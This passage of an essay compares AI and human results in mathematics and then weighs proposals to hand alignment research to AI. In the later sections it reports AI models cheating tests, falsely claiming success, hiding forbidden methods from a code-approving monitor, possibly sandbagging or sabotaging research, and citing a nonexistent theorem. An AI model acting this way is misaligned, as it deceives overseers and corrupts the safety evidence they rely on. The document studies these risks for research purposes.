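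Georgiev and colleagues extended the list to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the record on most, improved it on several and fell short of it on some. They add that experts could probably have made some of the same improvements with more traditional methods. AlphaEvolve's main advantage was that it needed only a few hours of preparation per problem, so the researchers could try it on dozens.

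These comparisons are demanding because the best known result is the best that anyone has published, sometimes after decades of work, but it may not be the best that people could find. If a record can't be improved, an AI that matches it has matched every possible human solution too, and Novikov and colleagues think this is likely for many of the ties. Otherwise, people may still be able to improve on the record, even if an AI set it.

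Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best when small changes to an answer lead smoothly towards a higher score, and that it sometimes struggles when they don't. Some runs went better when AlphaEvolve occasionally used a cheaper language model instead of only the strongest ones, perhaps because the cheaper model's suggestions were more varied, although they were usually worse. This resembles the earlier example in which a weaker solver helped a stronger one that had got stuck. On a harder problem, however, the cheaper model couldn't produce the most elaborate constructions.

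### Records that people took back

One of AlphaEvolve's first records, on a problem called the second autocorrelation inequality, lasted only a few months. The problem is to determine how flat a curve can be if it is made by combining a function with itself. A perfectly flat curve would score 1. The figures below come from *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* and *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a system similar to AlphaEvolve.

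| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Best before AlphaEvolve | 0.88922 |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 0.8962 |
| Jaech and Joseph, 2025 | 0.9414 |
| AlphaEvolve, later in 2025 | 0.9610 |

AlphaEvolve set its first record by improving on the previous one. The two human researchers then improved on that record by more than six times as much, after which AlphaEvolve regained it.

AlphaEvolve raised the record from 1.14465 to 1.1584 on a problem that compares how many different sums and differences the members of sets of whole numbers produce. Within weeks, Robert Gerbicz raised it to about 1.173 with his own construction.

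In both cases, AlphaEvolve had beaten everything people had published but not everything they could find. The comparison isn't quite fair to AlphaEvolve, because the people used computers and knew from its score that an improvement was possible. But mathematicians normally use computers and read about earlier records, so these results still count as solutions humans could find.

### Problems that people had solved but not published

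Most mathematical research consists of proofs, which are harder to score than arrangements of points. The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so the systems can't look up the solutions. Each failure therefore means an AI did not match a human solution with the budget it had.

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten *First Proof* problems in February 2026 and published their own solutions a week later. In preliminary tests, the best public AI systems struggled with many of the problems when given one attempt at each. Anyone could then try the problems with any AI system. Nobody formally graded the answers or checked how much people had helped, so the first batch has no official scores.

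The second batch was much stricter. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves, giving each one 24 hours and no human help. About 30 experts reviewed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least two referees read each solution, and the editors used their reports to place it in one of four categories: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The first two counted as passes. A solution with a gap could pass only if the gap was so easy to fix that the referee wouldn't need to see the correction.

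| System | Developer | Problems passed | Cost of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Team led from ETH Zurich | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | 1 | About $1,014 |

The three university systems are programs that call existing AI models many times, for example to write a proof and then criticise it. ProofCouncil and the Moonshot Harness mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro. Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its developers reported that technical faults had corrupted the run.

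Together, the systems passed seven of the ten problems, one more than the best single system. ProofCouncil produced no answer to problem 6 because its calls to OpenAI's model kept failing, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the Moonshot Harness both solved it. The table shows how hard the contributors found each problem.

| Problem | Contributors' account of the difficulty | Passed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | All but Momus |
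| 2. Discrete geometry | About four years, off and on, for the similar theorem it is based on | All but Momus |
| 3. Discrete probability | Hard to judge | ProofCouncil |
| 4. Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of the author's working time | None |
| 5. Random processes | Four to five weeks | ProofCouncil |
| 6. Lattice theory | Four to five months on the wider project | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, Moonshot |
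| 7. Combinatorial topology | A few hours | All four |
| 8. Matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | None |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Not very long, once one knows a trick | All but Momus |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | None |

No system solved three of the problems, and these were not the ones that took people longest. A graduate student might have managed problems 8 and 10, but referees rejected every AI solution to them or asked for major revisions. Problem 6 came out of months of work by two experienced mathematicians, yet two systems wrote essentially flawless solutions to it. A mathematician's estimate of a problem's difficulty can therefore be a poor guide to whether an AI will solve it.

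Part of the explanation is that the systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Richard Schwartz based problem 2 on his own proof of a conjecture about paper Möbius strips, which had been open for almost 50 years. All three systems that solved it adapted that proof, and two did not cite it. They matched the new human solution, but a person had already supplied the central idea. On problem 5, however, ProofCouncil found a different approach from the human one and proved a slightly stronger intermediate result.

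### A pass that did not include the human result

The third problem shows how a passing grade can hide a human advantage. Suppose three people each own a third of a company, and each attends its annual meeting with a probability of 40%. For those present to hold at least 40% of the shares, two or more of the owners have to come. The chance of that is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

This is less than 40%. The problem is to find every probability p for which, however people divide the company's shares, those present have at least a probability p of holding at least a fraction p of them.

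The human solution proves this for every p up to 10^-46 by connecting the problem to a well-known conjecture about sums of numbers. ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the result for fractions such as 1/5 and 2/7. The referees thought the result for fractions like 2/7 was new. ProofCouncil also showed that the inequality fails for all p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. It passed, but each solution covers values of p that the other doesn't.

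### What went wrong in the failed proofs

AI solutions often covered routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem almost identical to what it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues also describe solutions in which a model called a crucial claim standard when nobody had proved it.

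Some of these failures involve judging proofs as well as finding them. In *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro wrote the proofs and another criticised them. On problem 8, the critic accepted a proof that the referees later rejected because the papers it cited did not support a key step. On problem 3, the critic rejected every version, although the referees passed the last one. Such misjudgements could have led ProofCouncil to withhold a good answer or deliver a bad one. A proof is easy to check only when a computer can verify it or a competent referee has time to read it.

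The organisers looked for problems that AI couldn't solve by standard methods, and several models had already failed all ten in half-hour trials, so seven out of ten is not an estimate of the share of research problems AI can solve. Contributors only submitted problems they had solved, so the human score was ten out of ten by design. No single mathematician could have solved all ten in 24 hours, but the claim covers any solution humans could find. The three problems that no system solved are therefore evidence against the claim for the systems and budgets in this test.

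The test also left out a lot of what mathematicians do. Every problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, and the contributors had already worked out what to ask. Abouzaid and colleagues consider inventing new concepts and questions at least as important as proving theorems, but they have no way to test it yet. They scheduled a third batch for August to October 2026.

### Gaps that closed

These failures may be temporary. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, which met the gold-medal standard. About a tenth of the 630 contestants did as well, but at least five contestants solved the sixth problem, which both systems missed.

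The task in that problem is to cover a grid of 2,025 rows and 2,025 columns with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column. The obvious arrangement leaves a diagonal line of squares uncovered and uses 4,048 tiles. The best arrangement uses only 2,112 and relies on the fact that 2,025 is 45 squared. To find it, a solver has to abandon the diagonal pattern rather than refine it.

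That problem would not be a good test of progress for a current model, because solutions have been online since 2025. FrontierMath, a set of mostly private problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a better test. When Epoch released the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

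AI systems have thus matched the mathematicians on every problem in that set within 14 months. This supports the claim much more strongly than a high average would. But 43 problems are too few to rule out exceptions. An AI that failed on 6.7% of such problems would still have about a 5% chance of solving all 43 in a random sample.

The answer to a FrontierMath problem is also a number or formula, which a model can sometimes get right without a complete proof. Abouzaid and colleagues note that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to some of the problems and solutions. The large improvement is strong evidence that the difficulties of 2025 were not permanent, but it doesn't show whether Astra would pass the three First Proof problems that earlier systems failed.

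### A random sample of open conjectures

Reports about AI solving famous problems are harder to interpret. Companies announce successes but usually say little about failures, a bias that the mathematician Terence Tao criticises in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). They also often don't disclose how many attempts a system made or how much people helped.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) avoided this bias by choosing the problems before anyone knew which ones AI could solve. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers, randomly selected 200 papers and took one conjecture from each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first tried to prove or disprove each conjecture. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried those that remained, and GPT-6 Astra Pro made the final attempt. The later models could read the earlier attempts.

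The models produced purported proofs of 55 of the conjectures and purported counterexamples to 70 others, and left 75 unresolved. Another copy of the same model checked the 125 answers and accepted 84% of them, or about 105. No experts checked them, and a second copy may miss the same mistakes as the first, so Jenne and colleagues warn against treating these conjectures as newly solved.

Some of the answers are also less impressive than they sound. The reviewing model classified about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds as ones a specialist would normally try. Others relied on careless wording. One refuted a conjecture about graphs, which are networks of points and lines, with a graph that has only one point, a case the author had probably meant to exclude. Nine of the accepted proofs concerned conjectures that later papers had settled, and only three of those nine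 included an independent argument.

Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers and also reported the failures. The researchers had reviewed 21 of the answers, and judged five to be complete solutions and two to be promising. Eight contained useful progress, four contained little, and two solved an easier problem than the one the researcher had meant. No researcher reported that an answer presented as a solution to their actual problem was wrong.

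These results show that AI can settle some open questions cheaply. The typical first attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol cost about a dollar. But they don't show how AI compares with the best people on these questions, because nobody asked 200 groups of specialists to try the same conjectures.

### Hundreds of manuscripts to check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs. OpenAI says those without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Counting all 722 as solved problems would therefore be premature.

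A Lean proof removes most doubts about the reasoning, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The graph with one point shows that a valid argument can miss the real question. The total of 722 manuscripts also doesn't show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

Terence Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than mathematicians can verify, explain and absorb them. A website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, and Tao writes that many are probably correct. However, a substantial number are still waiting for an expert to volunteer to check them, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to do so themselves.

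### What new solutions show about problems people can solve

Even if the Lean proofs and expert reviews confirm that AI has solved many problems that defeated mathematicians, that wouldn't establish that AI can solve every problem mathematicians can.

AI solutions to open problems are still some evidence that AI can match what humans could find. Problems that many experts have failed to solve tend to be hard for AI too, and a model that solves several of them will probably solve most problems that take an expert a week. The more of these solutions experts confirm, the fewer problems we should expect to find that humans can solve but AI can't.

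The First Proof results are a reason not to expect AI failures on problems humans can solve to disappear entirely. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a long-standing conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. Within weeks, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed half of the First Proof problems, including two that the contributors considered suitable for graduate students. The contrast shows that a famous success is weak evidence of how well a company's AI will do on ordinary research problems. It doesn't prove that a single system can do the harder task and fail at the easier one, because OpenAI may have used a stronger model for the Erdős conjecture and may have given it much more time.

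People may also be able to solve a problem that is still unsolved. Jenne and colleagues point out that nobody has seriously tried to resolve some published conjectures. When an AI refutes such a conjecture with an example that a specialist would have tried, it saves the specialist some work but doesn't exceed human ability.

The conjectures that AI leaves unresolved could provide a more direct test. If mathematicians later settle some of the 75 from the random sample, humans will have found solutions that the models missed with the budget they had. Researchers could then give newer models the same problems, without access to the solutions, and count how many they still fail to solve. They would have to record how much the mathematicians had used AI, which will become harder as more mathematicians use it in their daily work.

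## Handing alignment research to AI that surpasses human researchers

One of the leading proposals for aligning superintelligence is to have AI do more and more of the research, even though a mistake in that research could lead a company to release an AI that it wrongly believes is safe. When an AI fails to settle a mathematical conjecture, by contrast, mathematicians can return to it years later, and nobody is harmed in the meantime.

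### Leike's minimal viable product

In 2022, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed that researchers aim for a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. He argued that people can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that aligning a superintelligence may not be among the ones they can solve. Building a research assistant is a smaller goal that people may be able to reach, and the assistant could then help them align more capable AI.

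Leike said this AI wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts. It could work faster and try many ideas at once. He thought alignment research had more promising projects than people to pursue them, so an organisation could make faster progress by paying for computing power. The AI also wouldn't have to be fully aligned. It could do the work without access to the open internet, and it wouldn't have to tell its users everything it knew, as long as it sometimes told them something helpful.

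Leike's proposal therefore doesn't need an AI that matches every human solution. An assistant that misses half of what people would find is still useful if it adds a few good ideas of its own and people continue their own research.

### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith has a more capable AI in mind, one that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He compares two ways to reach an aligned superintelligence. People could do all the research themselves, or they could first build this automated researcher and then work with it. His argument for the second way runs roughly as follows:

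1. Suppose that humans alone could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence.
2. Building an automated researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
3. Therefore humans could build an automated researcher.
4. With its help, they could do at least as well as they would have done alone, and faster.
5. Therefore, if humans could solve the problem alone, they could also solve it with an automated researcher, and probably sooner.

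The first premise is an assumption. If it is false, the automated researcher might still succeed where people would have failed, which is another reason to build one. If neither route works, Carlsmith thinks people should either never build superintelligence or first find ways to enhance human researchers.

The second premise is true almost by definition. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research at least as well as top experts, so anybody who can build one can build an automated researcher. But if a superintelligence is the only automated researcher people can build, it will arrive too late to help. Carlsmith therefore also claims that a less powerful researcher would be much easier to build, and he accepts that people can dispute this. Whether the plan saves time depends on how much easier it is:

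total time = time to build the researcher + remaining work / speed-up

Suppose humans alone would need 30 years to solve alignment. If they can build a trustworthy AI researcher in six years, and it does the remaining 24 years of work ten times as fast, the total is 8.4 years. If building that researcher is nearly all of the difficulty, it might take them 28 years, and the total would be 28.2 years. Carlsmith doubts that the difficulty is so concentrated, because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own. He also notes that building an AI first is a poor way to do some jobs, such as folding laundry.

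The plan could also become circular. If people need major conceptual advances to build the automated researcher, and need a lot of AI help to make those advances, that help has to come from a different AI. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can avoid this, because he thinks building an automated researcher mainly takes a lot of the experimental work that people already do. He would then use the automated researcher to run experiments on how to check AI work, including the conceptual work that is hardest to judge.

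### What changes when people stop doing the research

Premise 4 is easy to accept as long as people continue their own research, because they can still find whatever the AI misses.

Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the stage at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. People could use an automated researcher without a hand-off, by letting it work continuously, reviewing the results and stepping in only when they find a problem. After a hand-off, nobody supplies what the AI misses. The plan then does at least as well as people would have done only if the AI's solution is as good as theirs, which is what exceeding human capability was supposed to guarantee.

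Human research can also shrink long before anyone announces a hand-off. Suppose a company has 20 alignment researchers who each spend 80% of the week checking AI work. That leaves the equivalent of four full-time researchers to develop their own ideas. A persuasive but mistaken AI proposal could also displace a sound human one that the company would otherwise have adopted.

Matching human researchers may not be enough either. Carlsmith points out that automated researchers as good as top experts would probably do at least as well as those experts would with similar time and resources, but that this might be "cold comfort" if people still lost control of AI.

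### Whether enough time is left

Leike named timing as one of the main weaknesses of his proposal. Day-to-day experimental work on alignment resembles other machine-learning research, so an AI that speeds up one will probably speed up the other. Suppose that aligning a superintelligence would take people 30 years and building a dangerous one would take 20. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment takes three years and the dangerous system takes two, so alignment still comes too late.

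Leike thought that AI would probably take over machine-learning research anyway, so his proposal wouldn't change the overall pace. He may be right, but that doesn't give alignment research the extra year it needs in this example. Carlsmith therefore thinks companies and governments must still be willing to hold back more powerful AI. He thinks automating alignment research would shorten the wait, because human researchers are slow and scarce, and he considers it unwise to count on a long global pause.

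### Getting an able AI to deliver

An AI may be capable of excellent alignment research and still produce worse work. Carlsmith suggests a way to distinguish this from a lack of ability. If the AI does the task well when given differently worded instructions or a little extra training, it probably had the ability already.

One cause is that developers train AI by scoring its work, so it may learn to produce whatever scores well. For example, it might propose a research plan that fits its users' mistaken assumptions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites two examples from coding. On impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

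A shortage of examples can have the same effect. Alignment is a young field, so developers have little excellent research to train an AI on and few experts who can give it feedback. They also have to build suitable tools and adapt the training to the task. A company that does this only for its coding products may get mediocre alignment research from a very capable model. An AI might also hold back its best work, or sabotage the research, because it has goals of its own.

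Companies that want AI to design drugs or business strategies also need it to do more than score well, so they have a commercial reason to work on this problem. Carlsmith finds that encouraging but worries that solutions could arrive after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly.

### Alignment research with a score to improve

Two experiments at Anthropic show how well AI can do when researchers reduce an alignment problem to a number. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The aim is for the strong model to do better than its teacher:

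gap recovered = (strong model's score − teacher's score) / (strong model's best possible score − teacher's score)

Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their results, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But the method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using the company's own training system.

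Anthropic had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, because a single score measured success. Some agents still cheated. On the mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The company detected and disqualified such entries.

The agents' progress in the experiment also depended heavily on the setup. They made much more progress when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, they quickly settled on similar ideas. Giving them a strict procedure made their results much worse.

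Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader task covering ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, invented facts and giving in to a user's false beliefs. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and received a score. The agents could read one another's results, and they continued until they stopped improving or reached 48 hours.

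Several benchmarks measured each behaviour. With 1 as a perfect score, the result on each benchmark was

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring another. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

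The agents found improvements for all ten behaviours, and the top method for each also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the bad behaviour in most conversations staged by an automated auditor.

### Why the contest with 28 researchers was uneven

For seven of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. Each researcher had worked in AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea, which the team then implemented and scored in the same way. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

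The team does not treat this as a direct comparison because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents did so for up to two days. The AI result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so part of its lead may be luck.

The number of attempts matters even without lucky scores. If the human ideas were spread evenly, there were about four for each behaviour. Suppose that a typical AI method was no better than a typical human idea. The best of the 154 would still come from the AI about 97% of the time, and the AI would win on all seven behaviours about 83% of the time:

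(150/154)^7 ≈ 0.83

So winning seven out of seven is weak evidence that the AI's individual ideas were better. That may not matter to a company that only wants the problem fixed. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150, and trying 150 methods was affordable. Chen and colleagues suggest having people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

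The team also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and the results were similar to those of 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that individual ideas from experienced researchers no longer added much on these tasks. The agents may still have needed human research, because all of them had read the published literature. On the problem of giving in to users' false beliefs, 98% of the agents' methods built on one approach that human researchers had published in 2023.

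Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it tried to hide a forbidden method from the AI that approved its code. None of the 39 became a reported result, though a more determined agent might have been harder to catch.

The team also used one model to align a slightly more capable one, which is close to what Leike had proposed. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is an impressive result on the ten measured behaviours, but it is little evidence about problems that nobody has thought to measure.

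The title of Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), omits an important restriction, which is that the failures were "well-characterized". People had to decide what counted as deception and build benchmarks for it before the agents had anything to improve. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an AI works independently for days, because each test would take days instead of minutes. If research on making AI more capable still gets quick feedback, alignment research could fall behind even with very good automated researchers.

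### Alignment research without a score

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much worse when nobody gave it a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character.

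For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and further money for computing. It could search the web, run experiments and delegate work to other agents. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what it had written. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments without human help. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and both reviewers noticed that these resembled their own early approaches.

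The agents made their mistakes after those ideas ran into trouble. They tested the ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, then gave them up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried several ways to detect changes in the data, failed, and concluded that the signals it was looking for didn't exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

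Better judgement of the finished papers would not have been enough to fix them. An AI reviewer that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. They could learn that their approach was weak, but they did not find a better one. However, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, the AI reviewer might have rejected good papers too.

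A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar faults. This agent found more realistic data, but it used its whole budget in just over two days. The similar faults make it less likely that the software caused the first result, though the team spent less time adapting the software for this run.

Two questions are too few to show how often AI would fail at such research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The original authors had also spent much longer on the questions and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. They disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. Two of them, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan,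 made the predictions about persuasion and forecasting discussed earlier. The team released the reviews and much of the other evidence so others can check their judgement.

Together, the results of Chen's and Kirgis's teams suggest that AI performance depends heavily on the kind of task. With a reliable score and frequent feedback, Opus 4.8 found better methods than experienced researchers had proposed in a day. When it had to decide what evidence would answer a question, it produced papers that experts rejected. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, recommends separately tracking experimental research, conceptual research and work to make particular AI systems more aligned, because automating each has different requirements and risks.

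### What later studies found

More recent studies show a similar pattern, although most use AI judges or compare AI with people only indirectly. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten agents on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The agents had to find internal features that correspond to particular concepts. The best came close to the expert reference at finding features that respond selectively to the concept, scoring 92.91 against 98.92. They scored only 31.47 against 57.75 on whether the features could be used to change what the model wrote.

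In *Into the Unknown* (2026), agents had to write follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. The original papers' authors supplied the research directions, so a poor choice of topic could not explain a weak result. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents produced 135 papers and that none passed all three stages of grading. Only 21 passed the first stage, which checked whether the reported numbers and methods matched what the agent had done. Another AI, GPT-6 Astra, did the grading, and a paper failed a stage if it failed any one criterion.

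A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), describes a larger experiment in which almost 1,000 AI agents wrote 936 studies in 12 weeks. Two AI judges compared 202 of these studies with recent human papers, without knowing which were which.

| Average score out of 10 | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of experiments | 9.02 | 7.00 |
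| Fit between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The human lead in novelty and significance is small, and AI judges may favour the same kinds of research as the agents. People had also chosen the general research directions. The agents' high scores for rigour contrast with the many failures reported in *Beyond fabrication*, so neither set of AI judgements is strong evidence on its own.

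*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found that agents identified a human paper's broad problem more reliably than its specific method. Missing the human method doesn't necessarily make their work worse, because a different method may be just as good.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the best results still come from agents working with people, and that people are especially important for generating ideas when the task is to create a benchmark. This is compatible with the finding that human suggestions didn't help Chen's agents, because those agents already had benchmarks. Deciding what a new benchmark should measure is a different job, which the suggested division of labour leaves to people.

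The gap could still close quickly. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed without human help 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours in October 2026, up from 13% in March. OpenAI also says agents still struggle with research judgement and apparently finished work can contain serious mistakes.

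### Critics who think the plan will fail

Some critics object to getting AI to do "our alignment homework" at all. Carlsmith replies that nobody complains about AI doing our cancer research, and that people build AI precisely to do things they find hard.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects more specifically that an AI has to understand human psychology, computer security and AI design to do alignment research, which makes it more dangerous than an AI that only studies biology. Carlsmith accepts that narrower research would be safer, other things being equal. But current models have already learned about all these subjects from the internet, so he thinks the additional risk is worth taking. His reply is reasonable for models trained that way, though a company could train a biology model on a narrower selection of text.

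Other critics say that people need an extremely deep understanding of superintelligence to build it safely, just as engineers need to understand rockets, and that experiments won't give them that understanding. Carlsmith answers that engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors largely through research they could test. The analogy only partly supports his answer, because engineers could learn from a rocket that exploded and build another.

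Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute develop this difficulty into a detailed case against the plan. They assume the AI is not deliberately sabotaging anything. Before releasing each new model, developers need to estimate how likely it is to be safe. They can't test this by putting the model in a position to do serious harm, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and examinations of its internal workings. Somebody has to judge what each result means and how strong the evidence is as a whole. People make systematic mistakes in these judgments, and an AI that learns from their feedback may learn the same mistakes.

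The second judgement can go wrong even if every individual result is right. Suppose developers initially think that a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A safe model passes each of five tests 90% of the time, and an unsafe one passes each 30% of the time. The model passes all five. If the tests are independent, the odds that it is safe are

(0.9 / 0.3)^5 = 243 to 1

This leaves about a 0.4% risk that the model is unsafe. But if all five tests share a blind spot, so that a model that passes one always passes the others, the last four add no information. The odds that the model is safe are then only 3 to 1, and the risk is 25%.

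Human researchers can make this mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI, because copies of one model are likely to share assumptions and can produce far more evidence than anyone can check for hidden connections. AI may also make errors that people don't think to look for. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. And because training rewards work that looks right to people, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people overlook.

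In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. A company that has released a dangerous superintelligence may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

This objection still matters for Carlsmith's argument, even though his automated researcher does its work safely by definition. An AI that produced misleading safety assessments would not qualify, but its developers could believe that it did and act on that belief. They could be wrong even if the AI outperformed people at every task somebody can score, because it might make dangerous mistakes in the others.

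Developers could follow Carlsmith's plan and use an AI only about as good as top experts to improve their methods of checking before they trust it with more. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can handle evidence with shared flaws, so this step needs its own research.

Their objection also doesn't show that people would do better alone. If people need 30 years to align a superintelligence and a company will build one in five, human research will come too late even if it has fewer hidden mistakes. The danger of hidden mistakes is then a reason to slow the company down and keep people involved in judging the evidence, while still using AI for work that people can check.
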